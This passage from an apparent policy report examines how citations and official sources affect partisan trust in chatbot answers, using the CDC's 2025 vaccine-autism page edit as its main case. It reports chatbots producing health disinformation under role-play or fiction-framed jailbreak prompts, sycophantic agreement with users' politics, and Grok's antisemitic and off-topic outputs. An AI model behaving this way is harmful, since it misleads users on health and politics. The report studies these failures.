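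The newest of these studies suggests that being right matters far more than displaying a source. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the University of Copenhagen and Meta showed 5,151 American chatbot users one answer each. Each answer was about houseplant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and was either right or wrong. It appeared with icons for the chatbot's sources, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither.

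Warren and colleagues found that people who saw source icons trusted the chatbot slightly more than people who saw a confidence percentage, by 0.16 standard deviations, but the indicators tested often did no better than showing nothing. After the researchers told participants whether the answer was correct, the differences between indicators disappeared. People who had seen a correct answer then trusted the chatbot 1.9 standard deviations more than people who had seen a wrong one.

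In everyday use, people aren't told which answers are right. Before participants were told, they rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, at 3.78 versus 3.63 out of 5. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. An official link would let a careful reader catch an error like that, but most readers would need to open the link to notice it. In a separate survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. Ding and colleagues' participants checked about one cited answer in ten.

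Warren and colleagues also found that people's trust fell further after a wrong answer if the chatbot had signalled high confidence. An official citation could have a similar effect if readers take it as a promise that the figure is right and then discover that it isn't. But the researchers tested no political topics and didn't compare official sources with others, so their results can't show how Republicans or Democrats would respond.

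### Chatbots that cite one side's news

If readers rarely open links, a source may affect them mainly through its name. He et al. tested this with sources that many partisans dislike. They ran two experiments with 705 Americans, using a GPT-5.1 chatbot that searched the web.

1. Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. Half the headlines were true, and half of each kind favoured each party.
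2. They learned which news outlets the chatbot would use. One version drew on left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart.
3. They asked the chatbot about a headline. It began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, then explained its reasons and cited sources. Blue badges marked left-leaning sources and red badges marked right-leaning ones.
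4. They rated the headline again.

In the first experiment, 412 people used each of the two chatbots for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight headlines. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | False (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
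| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts from the chatbot shifted participants' trust in headlines by close to a full point in the right direction. This largely held even when participants thought the chatbot's politics opposed their own. Rating a headline twice can't explain the result, because trust rose for true headlines and fell for false ones. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since they rated each headline right after reading a verdict on it.

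There was one exception. In the first experiment, the chatbot's politics mattered for true headlines that were far from the participant's own politics. He and colleagues put participants, chatbots and headlines on the same seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and their statistical model for true headlines implies:

change in effect per extra point of distance from the chatbot = 0.099 − 0.051 × distance from the headline

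For a headline four points from a participant's own position, each additional point of distance between the participant and the chatbot reduces the gain in trust by about 0.11 points. A chatbot three points further away would therefore raise trust by about 0.3 points less, compared with an average gain of 0.93. On these headlines, chatbots that participants saw as moderately distant did better than those they saw as most distant. For headlines close to a participant's own politics, the chatbot's politics made no significant difference.

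The exception is small, but it concerns the kind of fact anchoring is supposed to help with, such as a correct unemployment figure that reflects well on a president the reader opposes. An answer from a source that seems to belong to the other side may be least effective for such facts. He and his colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines. They didn't find it in the second experiment either, probably because most people had picked a chatbot on their own side.

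When people could choose between the two chatbots, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate, correctly identifying 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. People who use the source they find more agreeable can therefore end up somewhat less well informed.

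### The power of a wrong verdict

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict lowered people's trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. So people's willingness to accept answers from a politically opposed chatbot helps them only if the chatbot is usually right.

Inconclusive verdicts can also lower trust in true claims. In the first experiment, trust in a true headline fell by 0.63 points when the chatbot called it unverifiable. The second experiment found a small rise instead, so the size of this risk is unclear. Even if a chatbot honestly says that it couldn't find an official record, a reader could take this as a sign that the claim is false. It would be safer for the chatbot to explain that its search failed and link to the place where the record should be.

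He and colleagues discuss an earlier study by DeVerna and colleagues, which found that fact-checks from ChatGPT didn't generally help people tell true headlines from false ones. That version of ChatGPT couldn't search the web and labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. The two studies are easier to reconcile if people tend to follow the verdict they get, whatever its quality.

These experiments can't isolate the effect of the citations because He and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions along with its sources, telling it to express left-leaning or right-leaning principles. They also told both versions to cite a fact-checking service such as Snopes or Reuters Fact Check where possible, so the two shared some sources. This probably kept both accurate, but it may also have put off some conservatives, who still trusted true headlines slightly less than liberals did even after fact-checkers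 had correctly rated them true. Neither version was designed to cite government agencies, so a chatbot based on official records could produce different results.

### AI labels and fact-checkers' labels

Hegemann's 2025 experiment is more direct evidence that the named source of a correction matters, at least for Republicans. She writes for LSE USAPP that she built a simulated social media feed in which invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. She randomly varied whether each post had a fact-checking label and whether the label came from AI, an independent fact-checker or other users.

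In one study, AI labels reduced engagement with false posts across all the different analyses. Labels from independent fact-checkers didn't reliably change Republicans' behavior. Labels from other users were more effective than fact-checkers' labels in the main analysis, but not consistently in the other checks.

The overall effect was small. Across all three kinds of label, engagement with misleading posts (reacting, reposting or commenting) fell by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%, a relative fall of about 3%. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of belief, since a person who comments to say that Trump is wrong counts as engaging.

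The fact-checkers' poor result seems to conflict with Martel and Rand's finding that fact-checkers' labels discourage sharing even among people who distrust fact-checkers. But the posts in Hegemann's study all endorsed statements by the leader of the participants' own party, which could make people more reluctant to accept a correction. She also counted reactions and comments, while Martel and Rand asked people what they would share.

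Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users, but she didn't test this. Some other research supports it. In a 2025 study by Horne, cited by He and colleagues, AI warning labels worked better than labels from other sources on people with little trust in news organisations. But Republicans tend to think chatbots lean left. Perhaps a short label marked "AI" gives them less to object to than a long answer from a company they know.

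Any advantage AI has may not last. Hegemann notes that in research from 2020, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. Because her own participants were all Republicans, she couldn't measure whether AI labels bring the parties closer together or would work as well on Democrats.

If she is right about the reason, naming a source could sometimes weaken an AI correction. A Republican who accepts a label from AI might resist the same label if it included "according to PolitiFact". Naming an agency the reader distrusts might cause the same problem.

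### Partisan sites that look like local news

Outside experiments, chatbots often cite whatever a web search finds, and readers can't always tell from a source's name who runs it. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots election questions related to 12 partisan sites styled as local news, six on each side. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site it cited as partisan.

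| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so one answer changes its score by about four points, and small differences in the table mean little. The overall rate may also be higher than an ordinary voter would encounter, because NewsGuard's questions were related to sites it already knew about.

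Alaska's Senate race shows how the name of a cited source might mislead a reader. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, a left-leaning network, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a real local news outlet, had to explain that it had no connection with the Alaska Independent. Someone who saw any of these names under an AI answer would have little reason to suspect a political campaign.

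Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published far more often during the period it studied, so this doesn't show that the chatbots preferred left-wing material. A Republican reader would still have seen more links to left-leaning sites than to right-leaning ones.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But news organisations have found similar problems. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT was picking up sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

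The problem also occurs on the right. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a Washington Post test in which chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an election website that one man built with AI. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude first used established voter guides from non-profits, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. A chatbot's sources can therefore change without notice to its users.

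None of these tests measured whether readers believed the answers. Together with the research on citations, they suggest a danger that readers will trust answers drawn from misleading sources, because a link can add a little trust even if few people look at where it leads. Developers therefore have a reason to use official records even if readers don't trust the government. A chatbot that takes a registration deadline only from election offices can't take it from a disguised campaign site. This protection is limited because official records cover who is on the ballot and how to vote, but not most of what voters want to know about a candidate.

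### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether an AI answer cites a government agency and reported the results by party. This would mean that the central claim for anchoring, that an official source can make the same answer credible to both Republicans and Democrats, has not been tested directly.

None of the closest studies compared official records with other kinds of sources. Li and Aral randomised links and compared the parties, but didn't vary the kind of source. A study by He and colleagues varied the sources' politics, but used news outlets. Renault and colleagues compared reactions to named chatbots rather than named sources. The 2016 experiments by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues used official crime and unemployment figures, but didn't test whether the same figures would have worked as well if attributed to another source.

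*Data is Personal* (2019), a study that didn't involve AI, used interviews in rural Pennsylvania to examine how people changed their rankings of a set of graphs after learning the sources. Most participants valued government sources. A very liberal participant said they would always trust the CDC, while a very conservative one said, "I believe they hide stuff," but few conservatives shared that view. Changes in ranking followed party lines more clearly for graphs from The New York Times, Breitbart and a medical cannabis company. These results are mildly encouraging for official sources, though the interviews took place before the pandemic and the recent falls in trust.

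A direct test would show people the same answer but vary the source it names. The unemployment rate for December 2025 would work well, because researchers could truthfully credit the same figure to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Associated Press, the Washington Examiner or the Economic Policy Institute. Each group would see one of these four names, and another group would see no source.

Comparing the bureau with no source would show the effect of an official citation. Comparing it with the Associated Press would show whether being official adds anything to being a recognisable source. Everyone would see the same number, so the researchers wouldn't confuse the effect of the source with the effect of learning the figure. They would then compare the parties:

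partisan difference = (Republicans' belief with the agency named − without a source) − (Democrats' belief with the agency named − without a source)

Zero would mean the citation helped or hurt both parties equally, and a negative result would mean it worked better on Democrats.

The researchers would also need to test different kinds of records, including roll-call votes and vaccine recommendations as well as statistics. Some should be good news for the president and some bad. They should ask people how much they trust the agency several days before showing them the answer, so that the question doesn't remind them of the president as they read it. Because trust in agencies shifts when the presidency changes hands, they would have to repeat the test under a president of the other party.

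Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a partisan difference of *δ* standard deviations, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, each either seeing the agency's name or seeing no source, they would need roughly:

people per group = 31 / *δ*²

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 780 people in each of the four groups, or 3,100 in total. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 12,400 in total. The smaller difference is more realistic, because citations have had such small effects in earlier experiments. The researchers could use fewer people if they asked each participant about several records and measured beliefs before and after every answer.

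Researchers should also measure what participants do afterwards. They could let some participants choose between an anchored chatbot and an ordinary one for their next question, and record who opens the links.

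## What should an AI do when an official source is altered or disputed?

When officials change a page without new evidence, an AI should answer from the research first, then report what the agency now says, when the page changed, and why the two differ. On vaccines, that answer will please more Democrats than Republicans. The developer also has to decide when an AI should stop relying on an official text first. The best test so far is the November 2025 change to the US CDC's page on vaccines and autism.

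### The page before and after

Until November, the CDC told readers that studies had found "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism", according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*. The Transmitter dates the change to November 19. In the new text, the CDC called this conclusion "not an evidence-based claim", saying that research hadn't ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. It also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

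Political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, devised the new text and told an employee in the acting director's office to post it, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. In the past, such changes went through the CDC's specialists in immunisation and developmental disabilities. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, later told The New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

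Part of the old message remained. "Vaccines do not cause autism" was still a heading on the page, now with an asterisk. According to a note at the bottom, the heading stayed because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the Republican doctor who chairs the Senate health committee and had backed Kennedy's confirmation. On a separate CDC page, The Washington Times (2025) found the statement that research continued to show "no relationship between vaccines and autism". A chatbot searching the agency's website that week could have found either answer, depending on which passage it retrieved.

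Medical bodies immediately rejected the change. The American Medical Association pointed to decades of studies showing no link between vaccines and autism, the Infectious Diseases Society of America called the edits "reckless and harmful", and the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics asked the CDC to take the false information down. Cassidy also said that vaccines do not cause autism and that any statement to the contrary was wrong. Sean O'Leary, who chairs the academy's infectious disease committee, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he no longer knew whether people could trust what came from the CDC.

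### What the evidence shows

The pediatricians' academy counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and none found a link between vaccines and autism. Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* describes one from 2019 that followed more than 657,000 children and found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The theory began with a 1998 paper that its publisher later retracted as fraudulent.

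Part of HHS's argument is correct. Its spokesman said that studies "have not definitively ruled out potential associations". On the revised page, the CDC objected that the MMR research is observational, meaning that researchers compared children's records without randomly assigning who got the vaccine. It also said that nobody had shown that several other infant vaccines do not cause autism. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, agrees that no study can prove that one thing never causes another. But that is true of every medicine and food, so an agency that applied the same standard everywhere could never tell the public that anything was safe.

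Evidence since the change has pointed the same way. *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* (Dolan, 2026) reported that children who received the MMR vaccine before age two were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism. Kennedy had promised to identify what was causing the rise in autism diagnoses. More than a year later, his researchers had missed their deadline and produced no evidence against vaccines, according to *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026). Trump nevertheless signed an order on August 10, 2026 to reduce the number of vaccines recommended for children.

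### How the new wording affected readers

Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and three colleagues tested the two versions in an experiment published in Science in 2026 as *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*. According to LISAvienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines*, the researchers split 2,989 American adults into three groups, which read the CDC's earlier statement, the revised statement or neither. Participants then gave their views on vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale.

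People who read the revised statement thought side effects were more likely, worried more about safety and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and agreed more with typical science-denial arguments, such as demands for impossible standards of proof. The effect was similar across political views, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

These results show the direction of the effect, but not that it was large. With about 1,000 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only an eighth of a standard deviation. Differences between the parties are harder to detect. Even if half of the participants had been Republicans and half Democrats, the effect in a comparison of two groups would have to differ between the parties by about a quarter of a standard deviation for the same chance of detection. The researchers also measured people's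 intentions to get vaccinated after a single reading, not whether they got vaccinated.

Still, the finding fits poorly with the theory that people ignore agencies they distrust. By 2026 many Democrats had lost faith in the CDC, yet its new wording seems to have unsettled them about as much as it did Republicans. This may be because many readers had no firm view. In April 2025, 63% of adults had heard the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, but fewer than 5% thought it was definitely true, and most chose "probably true" or "probably false", according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025).

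The experiment varied the text but not its source, so it can't show how much the CDC's name contributed to the effect. It suggests that a chatbot repeating the revised page could raise doubts about vaccines among voters of both parties, and perhaps lose some of their trust.

### How chatbots handled the change

A third of Americans used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year, according to a 2026 KFF poll, so it matters whether chatbots started using the new text. It seems no one has published an audit comparing their answers to an ordinary question about vaccines and autism before and after the change.

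In the closest study, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) tried to get six chatbots to write health disinformation on six topics, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. They ran the tests from November 27 to 30, 2025, starting eight days after the change. A third of their 90 prompts asked for disinformation directly, and the rest disguised the request by giving the chatbot a character to play or framing the task as fiction. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation. Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini often did when the request was disguised.

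That is reassuring about two of the chatbots, but a chatbot that refuses to write propaganda could still tell a worried parent that, according to the CDC, nobody has ruled out a link.

An earlier audit could serve as a baseline for testing whether the CDC's edit made chatbots' vaccine answers worse. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that experts judged 49.6% of five chatbots' answers problematic in February 2025, though the chatbots did comparatively well on vaccines. Researchers could repeat the vaccine questions now, but they would also need to test the 2025 models or otherwise account for changes in the models.

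People were already asking chatbots to judge the CDC. Vaccine safety was among the most common subjects in *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), a set of a million X posts collected between March and October 2025. In one exchange, Grok cited CDC data on the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative. When the user asked whether the CDC was reliable, Grok replied that it had a strong record but was "not flawless". That was a sensible answer at the time, but a month later such a general verdict would have been little help to someone reading the CDC's autism page.

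### Following the current official text

The simplest policy is for the AI to repeat whatever the responsible agency currently publishes. This is predictable, any reader can check it, and the developer doesn't have to decide which officials to believe. The AI's answers will be accurate as long as the agency's records are.

The earlier formula for deference shows how much a model's accuracy can fall when an official answer is altered. Suppose a model would answer 95% of vaccine questions correctly on its own, and adopts the official answer 90% of the time. While the official answer is right, the model is right 99.5% of the time. If officials replace that answer with a wrong one, the model's accuracy on the question drops to 9.5%. Averaged over many questions, deferring to the agency still beats the model's own judgment as long as the agency is wrong on fewer than 5% of them, even though it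 does far worse on the questions the agency gets wrong.

The current official text can also be hard to identify. In January 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. Three weeks later, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule, its first break with the CDC in 30 years, and at least 28 state health departments said they would follow the academy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule*. A federal judge then put the CDC's changes on hold. A parent in one of those states could reasonably consider the federal schedule, the judge's ruling and the state's advice all official.

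The loss of trust is mainly among Democrats. Days after the page changed, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,006 adults which of the CDC's two statements came closer to their own view, and whether they would accept the AMA's or the CDC's recommendation if the two disagreed about a vaccine's safety.

| Answer | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the CDC's old statement | 52% | 74% | 52% | 33% |
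| Closer to its new statement | 30% | 14% | 27% | 48% |
| Would accept the AMA's advice | 35% | 43% | 31% | 31% |
| Would accept the CDC's advice | 16% | 18% | 18% | 13% |
| Would accept neither | 21% | 8% | 23% | 32% |

Only one in seven Democrats preferred the new statement, and even among Republicans it fell just short of a majority. An AI that repeated the page would therefore give a wrong answer, put off most Democrats and still fail to match the views of half of Republicans.

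### Following the scientific consensus

An AI could instead answer from the weight of published research and the judgment of expert bodies, whatever the agency's website states. On autism, this gives the answer that AI researchers already treat as correct, which is that vaccines do not cause it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes a guide for grading chatbots' answers, with the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. The guide counts a reply that the science is "complex and still debated" as a failure, because it flatters the user by treating a settled question as open. A chatbot that summarised the CDC's new page would fail in much the same way.

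This policy can go wrong when officials know something that the literature doesn't yet show. In July 1999, the CDC told doctors to stop giving RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine approved less than a year earlier, after reports of bowel obstructions in infants. An AI that had stuck with the published trials would have given parents dangerous advice. Similarly, a model that learned the consensus from old training data may mistake a real update for political interference.

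The two cases look different to an outsider, though. In 1999 the CDC pointed to new case reports that other doctors could examine. In 2025 officials bypassed the agency's specialists, left a contradictory statement on another page and had no new study that persuaded outside experts. The Atlanta Voice reported that the revised page didn't cite a large MMR study that found no difference in autism risk, including among children with autistic siblings. An AI can check for signs like these without taking a position on Kennedy.

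Republicans are the harder audience for this policy, since only a third of them preferred the "no link" statement. But although they leaned towards the CDC's new wording, the Annenberg figures show that more than twice as many Republicans would take the AMA's advice as the CDC's. An answer that credits medical associations might therefore lose fewer Republicans than their views on autism suggest. The advantage is limited, because about a third of Republicans would accept neither organisation's advice and the question didn't mention autism.

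An AI can follow expert consensus on scientific questions, but many official records have no equivalent. When Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, the bureau's staff went on producing the unemployment rate by the same published method. No association of experts runs a rival survey of comparable size. An AI would have had no better source, so it should have kept citing the bureau's figure and mentioned the dispute. By contrast, the CDC changed the claim on its page without any change in the evidence behind it.

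### Reporting both, with dates and reasons

A fuller answer to the parent might read: "No. More than 40 studies of over 5.6 million people have found no link. The CDC used to say the same, but since November 2025 its website has said that studies haven't ruled out a link. The health secretary ordered that change without the agency's usual expert review, and the main medical associations reject it."

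Readers can check every statement in this answer, including the official one. The answer also keeps people who later look at the CDC's website from concluding that the chatbot hid or misread it. Half of the adults in the Annenberg survey didn't know which statement was on the website, and about as many guessed wrong as right.

The order of the sentences matters. An answer that began "The CDC says a link is possible, while doctors disagree" would contain two true reports but leave the reader with a false impression. Böhm and his colleagues don't object to communicating uncertainty, but they want it to come with a clear recommendation. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), they advise that uncertainty be proportionate and "placed in relation to the total body of knowledge". An answer that reported both versions without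 a conclusion would repeat the CDC's mistake.

Even a well-ordered answer exposes readers to a claim that raised doubts in the Science experiment, including some readers who would never otherwise have seen it. KFF's researchers also saw people online treat changes in official guidance as proof that the earlier guidance was a lie, so listing both versions with their dates could reinforce that belief. A chatbot can reduce these risks by mentioning the CDC only when the user asks about it or is likely to come across the page anyway.

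Nobody has measured how each party reacts to this kind of answer. Many Democrats would probably accept it, since three-quarters of them share its conclusion. Republicans who agree with Kennedy would still see the chatbot contradict him, but they would also see his department's position stated accurately, which the consensus answer leaves out. That may make the answer easier to accept, or it may just give them a reason to reject its first sentence. Researchers could settle this by repeating the Science experiment with a fourth group that reads both versions and a conclusion.

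### What the federal government asks of AI

The government can influence this choice as a buyer of AI models as well as a publisher of records. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

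Those principles don't require a chatbot to repeat official text, but they could support opposite answers about vaccines. A developer could argue that scientific inquiry requires a plain "no". An HHS official could reply, as the department has said, that the evidence is incomplete, and that a truthful answer must therefore acknowledge uncertainty. The agency buying the model would be the first to judge which reading was right, even if the disputed claim was its own.

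In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies that they must write the order's two principles into their contracts and collect documents from vendors to judge whether a model complies. These documents can include the results of tests for political bias, which gives companies a reason to measure it. But a test for bias needs a rule about which questions have two reasonable sides. If a tester decided that whether vaccines cause autism was such a question, a model that correctly said they don't would be scored as biased.

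The rules cover only federal purchases, so a company could sell one version of its model to the government and another to the public. But maintaining two versions costs money, and a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to avoid annoying the administration with either version.

The White House's March 2026 request for AI-ready federal data raises fewer problems, because datasets are mostly statistics, which officials can't rewrite as easily as a web page of advice. The request, part of its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, covers formats "for use in training AI models and systems", a phrase USAFacts quotes approvingly. Training on the data calls for some caution, because a model that learned a figure before the agency corrected it may keep repeating the old one.

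### What the developers' rules say

The four large American AI developers have each published something about political fairness or reliable sources, but none makes a government agency the final authority on facts.

OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant views on a disputed subject, especially those that reliable sources support. Anthropic addresses official sources most directly, accepting that Claude may disagree with scientific and government bodies when the evidence warrants it. It also asks Claude to be balanced where informed people disagree, but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app rule out medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus and could cause serious harm. All three sets of rules point towards answering "no" when a user asks whether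 vaccines cause autism.

xAI has published the instructions it gives Grok. In a version from July 2025, it told Grok to look for sources representing all sides, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. It removed the last of these instructions within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. These instructions leave more room for a chatbot to treat Kennedy's position as one side of a live argument.

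Published rules are only a rough guide to how models behave. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six developers. The scripted users differed only in the political identity they revealed, and each pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT tended to agree with whoever was asking, Google's Gemma refused everyone, and Grok agreed only with conservatives. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it didn't shift towards their view.

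The models' answers varied much less on climate change and Nazism, where five of the six gave every kind of user the same answer. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. Timoneda didn't test vaccines, but these results show that a model's answer depends heavily on whether its developer has classed the question as settled. Kennedy's edit didn't change the science, but it made the vaccine question look unsettled. A developer whose rule is "give both sides when authorities disagree" would have let that edit change the question's classification from settled to disputed.

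The companies' own bias tests don't resolve this. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts worded with different political slants, and Anthropic asks Claude to argue opposite positions and compares the results. Both tests check whether a model treats the two sides alike, so someone must first decide which questions have two sides.

### Government edits and company edits

Deference to official sources could let a government change what AI systems tell people by changing a web page. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, predicted in KFF Health News that the revised page "will be cited as evidence, even though it's completely invented". She was thinking of Kennedy's allies, but a chatbot that relies on government sites would cite it too. Models that accept a false answer because it comes with the words "verified source" would be unlikely to reject the page's claims. A few appointees could then alter the answers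 of several companies' chatbots in one afternoon, without a new law or any company's help.

The edit is a serious reason not to defer automatically to official sources, but elected governments are entitled to change official advice, even in ways that most scientists dislike. Kennedy held his post because a president appointed him and the Senate confirmed him. The edit was public, reporters noticed it within a day, and a later administration can reverse it.

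Companies have weaker claims to that authority. Timoneda notes that a developer can change its model's political behaviour without notice, and that nobody outside the company checks the political content. He compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped agreeing with liberal users on abortion but still agreed with conservatives. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which its developer, xAI, blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Like the CDC's page, those instructions were a short text that a few insiders could edit, but users couldn't read them at the time.

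Competition gives people some protection, since a user who dislikes one chatbot's judgment can try another. But this works badly if each party's voters settle on the chatbot that agrees with them. AI companies also aren't fully independent of the government. Those that sell to it have a commercial reason to set aside official claims less often, or only when the party in power won't mind.

Reporting both versions limits the power that officials and the AI's developer have over what readers see, but doesn't remove it. Officials can still get their statement in front of readers, but they can't use it to replace the evidence. The developer can depart from an official source only by showing what the source says and why the developer disagrees. The developer still chooses which sentence comes first. It could make that choice easier to check by publishing, in advance, its criteria for when its AI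 should stop treating an official page as the answer, and applying them to administrations of both parties.

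## What could earn trust on both sides besides an official source?

Agreement between people who usually disagree is the best-tested alternative to an official source, because X already uses it to decide which corrections to display. Explaining how a record is produced also looks promising, though researchers have tested this on elections rather than statistics. The evidence is weaker for citizen panels and for corrections from a politician's own side, and almost nonexistent for giving each party its own chatbot. Most of the research is American, and none of it tested a chatbot that cites official records.

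### Politically balanced panels

A developer that publishes criteria for departing from an official page still needs someone to apply them. A panel of ordinary people from both parties could do this. Before a system's release, the panel might decide whether the question of a link between vaccines and autism is settled, or which months to compare in an answer about unemployment.

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, studied how Americans would view panels like this on social media. In summer 2023 they asked 3,000 people about imaginary juries that decide whether posts are harmfully misleading. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each jury was fair, trustworthy and the right body to decide. They had to assume they disagreed with its decision, which is a hard test because people readily accept a jury that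 agrees with them.

| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Three subject experts | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Thirty laypeople, politically balanced, who pass a knowledge test and confer | 4.2 |
| Thirty laypeople, nationally representative, who pass a knowledge test and confer | 4.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
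| A coin flip | 2.8 |

In a study by Martel and colleagues, both Republicans and Democrats preferred experts to a small lay panel whose members took no test and had no discussion. People rated lay panels of 30 higher than panels of three, but rated panels of 3,000 no higher than panels of 30. Republicans rated the best lay panels above experts who could confer, while Democrats still preferred the experts and independents rated the two about equally. A developer might do best to have experts set out the evidence and a lay panel make the decision, although the researchers didn't test that combination.

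Participants never saw a jury decide anything, and even the best panels scored only about the middle of the scale. The algorithm's low score is a warning for AI developers, though people in 2023 may not have pictured a modern chatbot. Stanford HAI reported that people in an earlier survey about Facebook considered algorithms the most impartial way to moderate content but still found expert panels more legitimate. So an AI system that people consider neutral may still need human judges to be seen as legitimate.

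Thirty people can't review every answer a chatbot gives. They could check a random sample and publish the results, or rule on a few disputed questions in advance. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), Martel suggested a similar division of work, in which AI could pass claims it can't verify to professional fact-checkers and the public could rate the AI's own checks.

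### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes are short corrections that appear under posts on X. Volunteers propose and rate them, but a majority of votes isn't enough to publish one. Meta has adopted a similar system, and Meta's *Community Notes* explains the idea with an example of three sports fans. Two usually like the same notes about football, and the third usually dislikes them. When all three like a note, the third fan's approval is the most informative.

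X's software expresses this as a formula. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

predicted rating = baseline + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The baseline reflects how generous raters are in general and how generous this particular rater is. The software infers viewpoints from past ratings, without asking anyone's party, and these viewpoints tend to match left and right in politics. X publishes a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some other conditions (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*).

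Suppose left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, right-leaning raters have +1, and everyone's baseline is 0.3. The table shows two invented notes.

| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Helpfulness | Slant | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.20 | −0.50 | No |
| Note B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Yes, with enough ratings |

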